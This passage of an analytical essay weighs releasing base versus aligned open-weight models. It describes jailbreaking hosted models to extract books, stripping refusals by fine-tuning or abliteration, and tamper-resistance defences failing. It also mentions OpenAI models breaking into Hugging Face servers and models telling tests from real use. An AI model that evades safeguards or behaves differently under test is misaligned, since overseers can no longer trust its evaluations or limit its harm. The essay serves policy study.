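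The gap may be smaller for other models. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models that continue text and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception, having memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Both comparisons of base and aligned versions therefore used a family of models that memorises books unusually well.

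How researchers prompt a model also matters. Ma and colleagues gave the base model plain text but put the aligned version's prompts in a chat format, which may account for some of the difference. Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024) found in *Alpaca against Vicuna* that aligned models revealed more training text than their bases when the prompts did not resemble that text. They caution that this does not make aligned models more prone to leaks in general. The safest reading is that a base model repeats more training text than its aligned version when given the opening of a passage, which is also the natural way to prompt a base model.

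Alignment reduces this copying without removing the text from the weights. Liu and colleagues trained the aligned Llama to write passages of Haruki Murakami's novels from plot summaries, and it began to reproduce books by other authors. A company making a tool for novelists could cause the same thing by accident. Training on machine-written stories had little such effect on the other models they tested, and some fine-tuning reduces memorisation. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports that a small programming model had memorised 69% of the software licences in a test, but only 6% after further training on new code.

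Aligned models can leak memorized text without any retraining. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked four hosted models to continue books from their opening words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after one. Most attempts on books in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text, but the researchers extracted almost all of two such books from Claude.

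Releasing only the aligned version therefore gives authors some protection against ordinary users, but much less against anyone who retrains the model. There is less evidence on private information, because both direct comparisons tested books, not addresses or phone numbers.

Memorised books also give companies a legal reason to keep a base model private. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and authors suing the company could test that claim more easily on a public base model. The gpt-oss documents do not link this dispute to the decision to withhold the base model.

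### When someone else removes the obstacle

The main objection to aligned-only release is that one person can undo the alignment training and share the result with everyone else. OpenAI withheld its base models, yet within two weeks anyone could download Morris's approximation of the smaller one under a licence that allows commercial use. According to VentureBeat, this copy would give instructions for building a weapon, which the aligned version refuses to do. Someone who wants a model without refusals has little reason to care that the copy is inexact, but researchers need the original to learn what OpenAI's post-training changed. Withholding it may therefore hinder researchers more than people who mean harm.

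Supporters of aligned-only release can reply that defaults still protect everyone who isn't trying to get around them. Morris's model affects a child using a homework site only if the site's developer installs it. Most developers will probably choose the official version, as DeepSeek's download figures suggest.

DeepSeek published both versions, and its figures suggest that people overwhelmingly choose the aligned one even when the base is just as easy to download. If so, a good aligned version already protects most users, and withholding the base helps only where someone would otherwise have used it. A man trying to get into his ex-partner's email probably wouldn't use the base model, since it follows instructions poorly and a modified copy would suit him better.

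The company with the homework helper is a more plausible case. If no base model is available, the company has to start from a model already trained to be careful. How much this helps the fourteen-year-old depends on whether the model stays careful after the company trains it on homework.

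## The case for deciding by what the model can do without safeguards

People who hold a third view treat the choice between base and aligned versions as secondary. Anyone can try to remove the refusals from a model they have downloaded, so on this view the developer should first find out what the model can do without refusals. The developer can publish either version or both if the model can do nothing very dangerous, but should publish neither if it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Whether a homework helper stays careful after fine-tuning still matters to the students who use it, but on this view it shouldn't decide whether the developer publishes the weights.

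### The argument in steps

1. Someone with technical skill can remove the refusals from a published aligned version, and the model keeps most of its abilities.
2. That person can share the modified copy with people who lack the skill. For anyone who means serious harm, the aligned version is therefore about as useful as the base.
3. Severe, deliberate harms, such as a biological attack, should decide whether a developer publishes a model. *Supporters of aligned-only release reject this premise*, because they also want to protect ordinary users from everyday harms, and refusals do help with those.
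4. If a model without refusals would make severe harms much more likely, publishing it does more harm than good. *Some defenders of publishing both versions reject this premise*, because they think wide access helps defenders more than attackers.
5. A developer should therefore test what the model can do without refusals, and publish it in any form only if the results are acceptable.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines' July 2026 release framework, accepts the first premise and does not count refusals as a lasting safeguard.

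*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential users into four groups, from ordinary people who never modify weights to organisations with a developer's resources. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Tse and colleagues point out that a public download reaches all four groups at once, so a professional team can make a modified copy that ordinary people then use.

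A developer contradicts this argument by citing a dangerous model's refusals as a reason it is safe to publish. If the model is harmless, the developer could accept the whole argument and still choose which version to publish, perhaps releasing only the aligned one to protect schoolchildren.

### Where to draw the line

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a post for the company on 27 July 2026 that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He also called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledged that some people suspect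 it of protecting its business.

He thinks open models may carry more risk than closed ones, but he wants to use tests to determine how much more. He also doubts the July industry letter's claims about defenders. He argues that in biology, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years at best.

A cybersecurity incident supports the other side. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with a closed model, but the model's guardrails blocked the work. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open model, The Indian Express reports. This is only one incident, and it is weak evidence about biology, which worries Amodei most.

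The US government's AI testing programme is voluntary. On 4 August, officials told companies that it would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open models after all. The White House finalised the testing framework that month without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't easily check which account is right.

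Thinking Machines Lab proposes a series of steps instead of a single decision. A developer might first let selected defenders send prompts to a hosted model, then let vetted users fine-tune it on the developer's servers and let safety researchers examine its internals. It could then give the public monitored access, and finally let anyone download the model. At each step the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports, and it may never reach the final step.

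This path suits a company that sells hosted fine-tuning. Thinking Machines admits it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify each step or what should halt the process. Without those rules, a developer could describe almost any release as following the framework.

According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They propose three zones for deciding how to release a model. A model in the green zone is safe enough to publish even if someone modifies it, one in the yellow zone needs restricted or staged release, and one in the red zone stays private. The green zone covers the base model and "uncensored" copies, so a developer can't move a model into it by adding refusals.

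*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a research group in Brussels, would allow open release only if the developer provides credible evidence that it can manage the risks. Most models could remain fully open. For some of the most capable, only verified researchers could download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe to open at any tier. They also want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds, whereas Thinking Machines Lab describes a process that the developer runs itself.

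Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would tolerate far more danger before opposing a release. He wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Greenblatt estimates that open models with this ability would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic. He puts Covid-19's death toll at 30 million, so an extra 0.1% chance each year of a pandemic that deadly would account for 30,000 of those deaths. The rest presumably comes from his view that the added chance is somewhat higher and that some outbreaks could be much worse.

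He still thinks the benefits of release would probably outweigh these deaths. Open weights help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks this lowers the risk, which he puts at roughly 30%, that AI systems will take control from humans. But he won't campaign for such releases, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He expects open release to become harmful on balance once models make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help.

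Greenblatt's calculation depends on researchers using the large models. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's biggest models and mostly worked with models of 8 or 32 billion parameters, which again suggests that small models would be enough for much of this research. Others in the discussion expected researchers to move to larger models over time. Greenblatt also grants that open weights would matter much less if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, as staged release would.

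### No worse than what people can already download

Thinking Machines Lab judged Inkling mainly by its marginal risk over existing open models, and OpenAI made a similar comparison for gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI relied more on this comparison than in earlier releases because it could do so little after publishing the weights. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities compared with other open models but did not substantially advance the frontier, and this helped it decide to publish.

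The rule is sensible for a single release, since a third model that gives attackers the same help as two existing ones adds little. The trouble starts when each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Let $c_n$ be the dangerous-capability score of release $n$, with its refusals removed, and let $b_n$ be the best score among models that people can already download. A developer who allows a small increase $\varepsilon$ will publish if

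$$c_n - b_n \le \varepsilon$$

The highest possible score starts at $c_0$ and rises by $\varepsilon$ with each release, reaching $c_0 + n\varepsilon$ after $n$ releases.

Suppose the score is the percentage of novices who complete a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help. In this made-up example, the best downloadable model starts at 10%, and five developers each allow an increase of up to three points.

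| Release | Score without refusals | Best model already available | Increase | Passes? | Total rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 10% | 2 points | Yes | 2 points |
| B | 15% | 12% | 3 points | Yes | 5 points |
| C | 17% | 15% | 2 points | Yes | 7 points |
| D | 20% | 17% | 3 points | Yes | 10 points |
| E | 23% | 20% | 3 points | Yes | 13 points |

Every release passes, even though novices using the best model now succeed at more than twice the original rate of 10%. If the developers had compared each model with that original rate, they would have stopped at release B.

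*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should not judge open releases against earlier open releases, which it calls a "slippery slope". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies also compare their models with those they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a forum post, points out that a developer can get around a limit on each increase in risk by taking smaller steps, and that the total rises faster when more companies take them. The post concedes that adding up the companies' risks can overstate the total, because the risks overlap.

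Even a model no more capable than its rivals can add risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists conditions that must hold for misuse not to increase. People who mean harm must already know about the rival model and be able to switch to it easily, and they must gain nothing from using the two together. The first condition might not hold if a famous company's model reached people who had never heard of an obscure equivalent. Accidents are also likely to increase with the number of users, even when nobody gains a new ability.

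Defenders of the rule can reasonably reply that if a model that scores 17% is already public, withholding another at 17% protects very few people and leaves open releases to developers who may test less. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's comparison as a "moving target" in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, but they also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable evaluations. Williams and colleagues grant that relative risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and hard to predict. A model with a given score may also become less dangerous over time, for instance if companies that make DNA to order screen their customers better.

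The rise in the table comes from the permitted increase, and allowing no increase would stop it. But tests are too imprecise for a developer to enforce that limit exactly, and one company that ignored the rule would raise the baseline for everyone else. Developers can therefore use the rule to judge whether one more model matters, but not whether the total has become too dangerous. To judge the total, they need a second comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about which kind of baseline they used, and recommends that they state which one clearly.

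The same problem affects the argument that a base model adds little danger once the aligned version is public. Developers would avoid it by testing both models without refusals before releasing either one.

### What a test can miss

Published weights stay the same while the tools around them improve. Suppose a developer tests a model in January with every method it knows and finds nothing alarming. By December, someone may have written better software for guiding it through long tasks, or trained it on answers from a stronger model. The model could then do more than the January test found, and nobody could withdraw the published weights.

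OpenAI's researchers considered this risk for gpt-oss by asking how far stronger methods of drawing out its abilities could raise the model's scores, and how easily outsiders could use those methods after release. Tse and colleagues explain that a test based only on a model's replies gives a lower bound on how dangerous it could become. Testers get a better estimate by attacking the weights directly, though they can only try attacks they have thought of. Models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes the results harder to trust.

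Base models' capabilities are especially easy to underestimate. A tester who prompts a base model with a few worked examples may see much less capability than an attacker could get from the same model through skilled post-training, as Kimi K2's scores suggest.

Tse and colleagues would leave a safety margin by treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. This is sensible, but nobody knows how large the margin should be. Staged release can also help, because outsiders may find problems the developer missed while the developer can still shut off access. But it only postpones the final decision, and a model that looks safe after six months on a server may still prove unsafe two years after its release.

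Applied strictly, this objection would rule out nearly every release, since no test can anticipate every future tool. It is strongest when a model scores just below a dangerous level, and much weaker when the model is far less capable than others that people have studied for years.

### Questions of fact that divide the three views

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much a researcher's freedom should count against a student's safety. But much of it turns on facts, and some of these remain uncertain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how well safeguards for open models will work, and how much risk these models add compared with closed ones. The following questions matter most for the choice between versions:

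1. How easily can people remove safety tuning, and how much ability does the model lose? If removal is difficult or badly damages the model, the case for aligned-only release becomes much stronger.
2. Once nothing makes it refuse, is a base model more dangerous than a modified copy of the aligned version? If they are about equal, withholding the base does little to stop attackers.
3. Does an aligned version stay careful when a downstream developer fine-tunes it, and is a product built on the base less safe? The argument about the homework helper depends on the answer.
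4. Can a developer leave dangerous knowledge out of a base model without making it much less useful? If so, it could safely publish both versions of some models that it would otherwise have to keep private.
5. Who suffers when a release goes wrong, and who has to answer for it? The case for publishing both versions is weaker if the harm falls mostly on people who had no say in the release and cannot hold anyone responsible.

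## How safety tuning is removed and what that costs

Anyone who has the weights of an aligned model can remove most of its refusals, often cheaply and with little loss of ability. This is possible because safety tuning mainly changes whether a model starts to answer a harmful request and has much less effect on what the model knows.

### Why refusals are fragile

A language model writes one token at a time, each fitting the ones before it. An answer that opens with "I'm sorry, but" naturally continues as a refusal, even from a base model, while one that opens with "Here is how" continues with instructions. Safety tuning can therefore produce refusals by changing little more than the opening words.

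Researchers can check this by comparing an aligned version with its base at each position $t$ in an answer. They give both models the same text so far and measure how much their predictions for the next token differ:

$$D_t = \sum_x p_{\text{aligned}}(x) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $x$, and $D_t$ is zero where the two models make identical predictions. Suppose the aligned version gives a 98% chance to an opening that refuses, and the base gives it 21%. If all other openings count as a single alternative, $D_t$ is about 1.4. A few words later, when the text so far is "I can't help with", the two models may make nearly the same predictions, which would bring $D_t$ close to zero.

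Aligned models depart from their base models "almost exclusively over the first few output tokens", as *ShallowDefend* (2026) summarises it. Qi and colleagues described this pattern in 2024 and called it shallow alignment. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces it to the way each token follows from earlier ones. Once training has fixed the opening of a refusal, the rest mostly follows, so the model may never learn to stop a harmful answer it has already begun.

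*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects other evidence that safety tuning is fragile. Refusals seem to depend on a small fraction of a network's neurons, and as few as ten harmful training examples have been enough to undo them. The paper also cites a theoretical result by Ji and colleagues, who argue that further training erodes what a model learned from a small dataset faster than what it learned from a large one. Safety datasets are tiny compared with the trillions of tokens of pretraining text, so a retrained model tends to return towards its pretraining behaviour.

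This evidence does not show that post-training changes only style. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. Kimi K2's large gains on programming problems also came from post-training. The narrower claim that refusals are easier to change than knowledge is well supported, and it fits the finding by Du and colleagues that facts stay in much the same places in the model after post-training.

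Thinking Machines observes that researchers needed direct access to open weights to learn how shallow refusals are. This supports the scientific case for openness, but the same discoveries made refusals easier to remove.

### Two ways to remove refusals

The older way to remove safety tuning is to fine-tune the aligned version on examples in which harmful requests get answers, so that the model learns to comply. This training can be short because the model has little new to learn. Even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals by accident.

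The other approach edits the weights directly. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in the chat models they studied depended largely on a single direction in the network's internal state. After the weights are altered so that the network can no longer use that direction, the model rarely refuses. People call this "abliteration", and software now automates it.

In May 2026 the Financial Times tested such software on Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. The journalists removed the model's safeguards in less than ten minutes "without any specialist hardware", according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the story as republished in The Irish Times. The altered model then responded on topics that the original had refused to discuss. The article doesn't describe the computer, but the weights alone take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual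 precision, so the journalists may have used a compressed copy. Google told the newspaper that the technique is a known challenge for all open models, and Meta declined to comment.

Removing safety tuning from much larger models may cost more. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, one of the largest open models, in which an expert cut refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. This is a second-hand account from a little-known website, so the figures need checking against the original evaluation.

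### How much ability survives

A model that agrees to everything is not much use to an attacker if removing its safety tuning has ruined it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this most systematically in *TamperBench*, attacking 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, including harmful and harmless fine-tuning. The models included base models, aligned versions and five variants that other researchers had trained to resist such attacks.

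For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 configurations and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth of its original value. A model that began at 45%, for example, had to stay above about 40%. They graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. All 21 models scored at least 0.74, each under the attack that was most effective against it, and the ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

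The researchers themselves set the limit on lost ability, so the result shows that a careful attacker can remove refusals with little such loss, not that every attacker will. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit and looked only for the most harmful answers, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Their harm score is also imperfect, because a convincing answer can still be wrong.

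Most of these models are small. In a preliminary test on two larger ones, fine-tuning on harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama 3 70B to 0.93, slightly higher than their 8-billion-parameter counterparts under the same kind of attack. These results give no evidence that size protects a model, but they don't show what happens at a trillion parameters.

Direct editing has subtler side effects. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) asked two aligned models and their edited copies to predict whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall each week. All four models read the same briefings and together made 21,600 predictions over 18 weeks of market data. The original models never refused the task, so any difference was a side effect of the editing.

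The edited copies predicted a rise more often, by 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma and 7 for Alibaba's Qwen. They also used fewer words of doubt when they criticised their own predictions. Their stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. Both copies still followed instructions well, with a small decline in Gemma. The study is one independent researcher's draft, and one person had made both edited copies, so another person's edits might have different effects. The results suggest that a company using an edited copy for ordinary work could get a model with different judgement without noticing.

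The removal of safety tuning is often incomplete. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, who found that modified models complied with 74% of unsafe requests. If one modified copy does not comply, however, an attacker can try another.

### Copies that anyone can download

Most people who want a model without refusals can use one that someone else has already modified. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 directly edited models, up from about 600 in 2024. NPR doesn't credit the count to an outside researcher. A separate comparison by a research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security found that directly edited models now outnumber those altered in other ways.

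10a Labs, a research company, counted modified models of every kind published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, mostly made by other people so that the models could run on ordinary computers. Both counts are inexact because 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the listings, and no human checked a sample to measure its error rate.

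The trend is probably more reliable than the totals. People published about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the automated software appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of people making them also grew, from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Before the software appeared, the work required some understanding of a network's internals.

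Repackaging makes a model hard to withdraw. If Hugging Face deletes the original, compressed versions remain under other accounts and on other sites. One account with 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but 10a Labs reports that other copies of those models still circulate. Three accounts made about half of the repackaged copies, so a site would slow the spread more by acting against a few large repackagers than against hundreds of people who each publish one model.

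The maker of one program that removes safety tuning told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He has an interest in the program looking popular, and downloads don't measure harm, since one person can download the same model repeatedly or never run it. Some users have legitimate reasons, such as security research or simulating terrorist attacks for the police. NPR notes that people run these models on their own computers, where developers cannot see their prompts.

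Public software projects give slightly better evidence of how people intend to use modified models. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. Its AI classifier labelled a quarter of the projects explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous. These figures don't show what anyone did with the projects.

### The reconstructed gpt-oss base

Jack Morris showed that an outsider can undo a model's assistant behaviour as well as its refusals when he published a modified gpt-oss-20b within two weeks of OpenAI's release. He reasoned that if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a small correction might be enough to make the model continue text again. He trained about 60 million parameters, equal to 0.3% of the model's 21 billion, on ordinary web documents. VentureBeat reports that the training took four days on eight Nvidia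 chips.

That is 768 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,500 to $3,100 at the $2 to $4 an hour implied by Mowshowitz's estimate for gpt-oss.

Morris says he recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", meaning the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, but not its weights. Let $\Delta$ stand for everything OpenAI's post-training changed, and $C$ for Morris's correction. Then

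$$W_{\text{aligned}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta$$

$$W_{\text{Morris}} = W_{\text{aligned}} + C = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta + C$$

Morris's correction $C$ would restore the original model only if it equaled $-\Delta$ exactly. Morris didn't know $\Delta$, and he changed only a small part of the network, whereas OpenAI probably changed much more. His correction counteracts some effects of post-training but leaves the changes themselves in the weights. Two networks with different weights can still produce similar text.

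Morris's model may produce text similar to that of OpenAI's original base model on ordinary web pages but differ from it elsewhere. When a prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant, Morris's model sometimes still answers like a polite chatbot, and it can carry out reasoning tasks in OpenAI's chat format with some loss of quality. VentureBeat describes the chatbot manner as a trace of alignment, but true base models sometimes imitate chatbots too. Without access to the original, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the manner comes from alignment or from such imitation, or measure how much the two models differ.

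### What withholding the base achieves

Suppose a developer has published the aligned version and is deciding whether to publish the base. Some people want a model without refusals, and each is willing to make a certain effort $w$ to get one. Using the base takes effort $b$, which includes learning to prompt it or training it to follow instructions. The easiest other route takes effort $r$. Withholding the base stops a person only if

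$$b \le w < r$$

Withholding the base model stops only people whose patience, $w$, is at least $b$, the effort needed to use the base model, but less than $r$, the effort needed to remove the safety tuning from the aligned version. People with less patience than $b$ couldn't have used the base model anyway, and those with patience of $r$ or more will remove the tuning instead. If removing the tuning is easier than using the base model, no value of $w$ satisfies this condition, and withholding stops nobody.

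The following numbers are invented. Imagine 1,000 people who want a model without refusals:

| Most time they would spend | People |
|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 600 |
| 1 to under 5 hours | 200 |
| 5 to under 10 hours | 100 |
| 10 to under 40 hours | 70 |
| 40 hours or more | 30 |

Getting useful answers from the base model takes 10 hours. Removing the safety tuning from the aligned version takes 40 hours by hand or 5 with automated software, and finding and running a copy that someone else has already modified takes 1.

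| Easiest other route | Succeed if the base is public | Succeed if it is withheld | Stopped by withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by hand (40 hours) | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Automated removal (5 hours) | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| A modified copy (1 hour) | 400 | 400 | 0 |

While removing safety tuning still takes skill and no copies of the model without it are circulating, withholding the base model stops 70 of the 100 people who would otherwise have succeeded. Once such a copy is available, 400 people succeed whether or not the developer releases the base model, and the additional 300 succeed because of the copy.

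For a popular model, the first row may not last long. The maker of the removal program told the Financial Times that he had removed the safety tuning from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. That is his own claim, but even Morris's two weeks would be a short delay for a model that people may use for years. 10a Labs' data fit the idea that convenience matters most. The number of projects built on modified models began to climb in mid-2025, months before automated removal increased the supply and at about the time packaged copies became easier to install.

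Withholding the base model could matter more when few people bother to modify the aligned version. About 41% of the models in 10a Labs' count have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home computers. A huge or obscure model might go longer without a good modified copy. But a huge base model is also difficult to run, which raises $b$ as well as $r$. Few people would put much effort into an obscure model when a well-known alternative is available to download.

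The calculation also assumes that every route produces an equally useful model. If a base model could do something dangerous that a modified copy couldn't, some people would accept the extra effort of using it, and withholding the base model would deny them that ability. The calculation leaves out cases like the homework helper, whose developer isn't trying to avoid refusals.

### Training meant to resist removal

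Developers could make withholding more effective by raising $r$. Researchers have tried to do this by training aligned models so that harmful fine-tuning fails, takes much longer or damages the model. Some methods simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights to withstand it. Others are meant to scramble the internal patterns that lead to harmful answers.

These methods have mostly failed when other people tested them. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to models of about 8 billion parameters and attacked the resulting models. Four left harmfulness within 0.04 points of the undefended aligned models. Two others cut Llama's MMLU-Pro score from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, and the attacks still produced harmful answers. A published Llama model trained with TAR, one of the best-known methods, scored 0.12 points lower on harmfulness under its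 worst attack. But even before any attack, it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the ordinary version, a loss few developers would accept.

Defences had some success against weak attacks. When the researchers limited an attacker to brief training with little harmful data and tuned a defence called Booster against that attack, the harm score for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might stop an amateur who gives up early, or a company that weakens refusals by accident. Booster failed against the full attack, however, and an amateur can still download a copy that someone more persistent has modified.

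Retraining can also undo methods that try to erase dangerous knowledge after pretraining. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had gone through nine such methods. The models initially scored between 20% and 34% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. At one training speed, all nine rose above 60% within about 20 to 70 updates to the weights. Such quick relearning suggests that the methods had hidden much of the knowledge rather than erased it.

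*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that papers proposing defences commonly claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best defence tested by outsiders lasted several hundred fine-tuning steps. One step can use many examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Even if a defence lasted thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome it.

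Rosati and colleagues also explain why it is hard to do much better by slowing training down. For a simplified, bowl-shaped problem, they use a standard result about the number of steps $k$ that the best method of its kind needs:

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2Ld^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the published weights to the ones the attacker wants, and $\epsilon$ is the error the attacker will accept. $L$ measures how sharply the slope of the training penalty can change. When $L$ is large, the attacker has to take small steps to avoid overshooting. A developer can therefore slow the attack by raising $L$, but the attack's length grows only with the square root of $L$, so making it ten times longer takes roughly a hundredfold increase.

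The researchers found a way to raise $L$ as far as they liked without changing the model's answers. The method slowed ordinary fine-tuning, and applying it to gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds. They then proved that an attacker who understands the method can restore fast training by adding to the model, and that the added size grows only linearly. The proof covers a broad class of defences that slow training, including their own. It doesn't rule out a defence that works in some other way, but they know of no method that definitively prevents people from retraining open weights.

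If someone finds a durable defence against the removal of safety tuning, the choice of which versions to release will matter much more. If a developer publishes an unprotected base model alongside a tamper-resistant aligned version, attackers can easily bypass the protection by training the base model to follow instructions themselves. Tamper-resistant tuning would therefore be worthwhile only if the developer also withheld the base model or protected it another way, perhaps by leaving dangerous material out of pretraining.

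## What each version can do once nothing makes it refuse

The base model has no safety tuning to remove, but it follows instructions poorly, while the aligned version is a capable assistant that sometimes refuses. A model's knowledge, willingness to answer and skill at long tasks come from different stages of training, so it helps to consider them separately when judging which version would be more useful to someone who means harm.

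### Knowledge, willingness and skill

To help a criminal break into a company's network, a model must have learned how software fails and must respond when the criminal names a target. It also has to carry out a long series of actions, reading the result of each and trying something else when one fails.

Both versions have the knowledge gained in pretraining, and an attacker can easily get either one to answer. Skill at long tasks with tools, however, comes largely from post-training. If this is right, an aligned version stripped of its refusals has both the knowledge and the skill an attacker needs, while the base model still needs training to work with tools. A developer that withholds the base model for safety but releases the aligned version would then be releasing the more dangerous of the two.

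Skill at long tasks matters more than exam scores suggest, because errors multiply. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing a task with $n$ steps is

$$P = p^n$$

A model that gets 95% of steps right would finish a 32-step attack 19% of the time, while one that gets 99% right would finish 72% of the time. These figures are too low, because real systems can often retry a failed step. Even so, a base model could do nearly as well as its aligned version in an exam but much worse in an attack.

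### DeepSeek V4 before and after post-training

DeepSeek reports scores for both the base and aligned versions of V4, which allows a rough check of this account. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its aligned version can answer directly or reason at length first, at a high or maximum setting.

| Test of V4-Pro (scores in %) | Base | Aligned, direct | Aligned, high | Aligned, maximum |
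|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 73.5 | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (recall of facts) | 55.2 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | Not reported | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (tasks at a command line) | Not reported | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| Toolathlon (tasks with many software tools) | Not reported | 46.3 | 49.0 | 51.8 |

Only MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA Verified have scores for both versions, and DeepSeek gave the base model worked examples but used other settings for the aligned version. The base model's ten-point lead in recall over the aligned version's direct answers may therefore mean little. But Kimi K2 shows a similar pattern, in which post-training improved problem-solving but did not improve recall.

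Comparing DeepSeek's two sizes avoids this difficulty because DeepSeek tested both under the same conditions at each stage. Before post-training, V4-Pro beat the much smaller V4-Flash by 25 points on SimpleQA Verified. After post-training, at the maximum setting, it led by 24. On problems from a February 2026 maths competition, the two aligned versions scored 95.2% and 94.8%. DeepSeek did not test the base models on that competition, but they were seven points apart on an older maths test. Post-training seems to have closed the gap between the two sizes in mathematics but left the gap in knowledge about the same.

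Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports a more striking case. Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters, against Inkling's 975 billion, and scores about half as high on factual recall (20.6% against 43.9% on SimpleQA Verified), but it is better at using software tools (54.4% against 45.5% on a revised version of Toolathlon). The lab released it two weeks after Inkling and may have improved the training in between, so size may not be the only difference. Still, a model can evidently be good at finishing tasks with limited factual recall.

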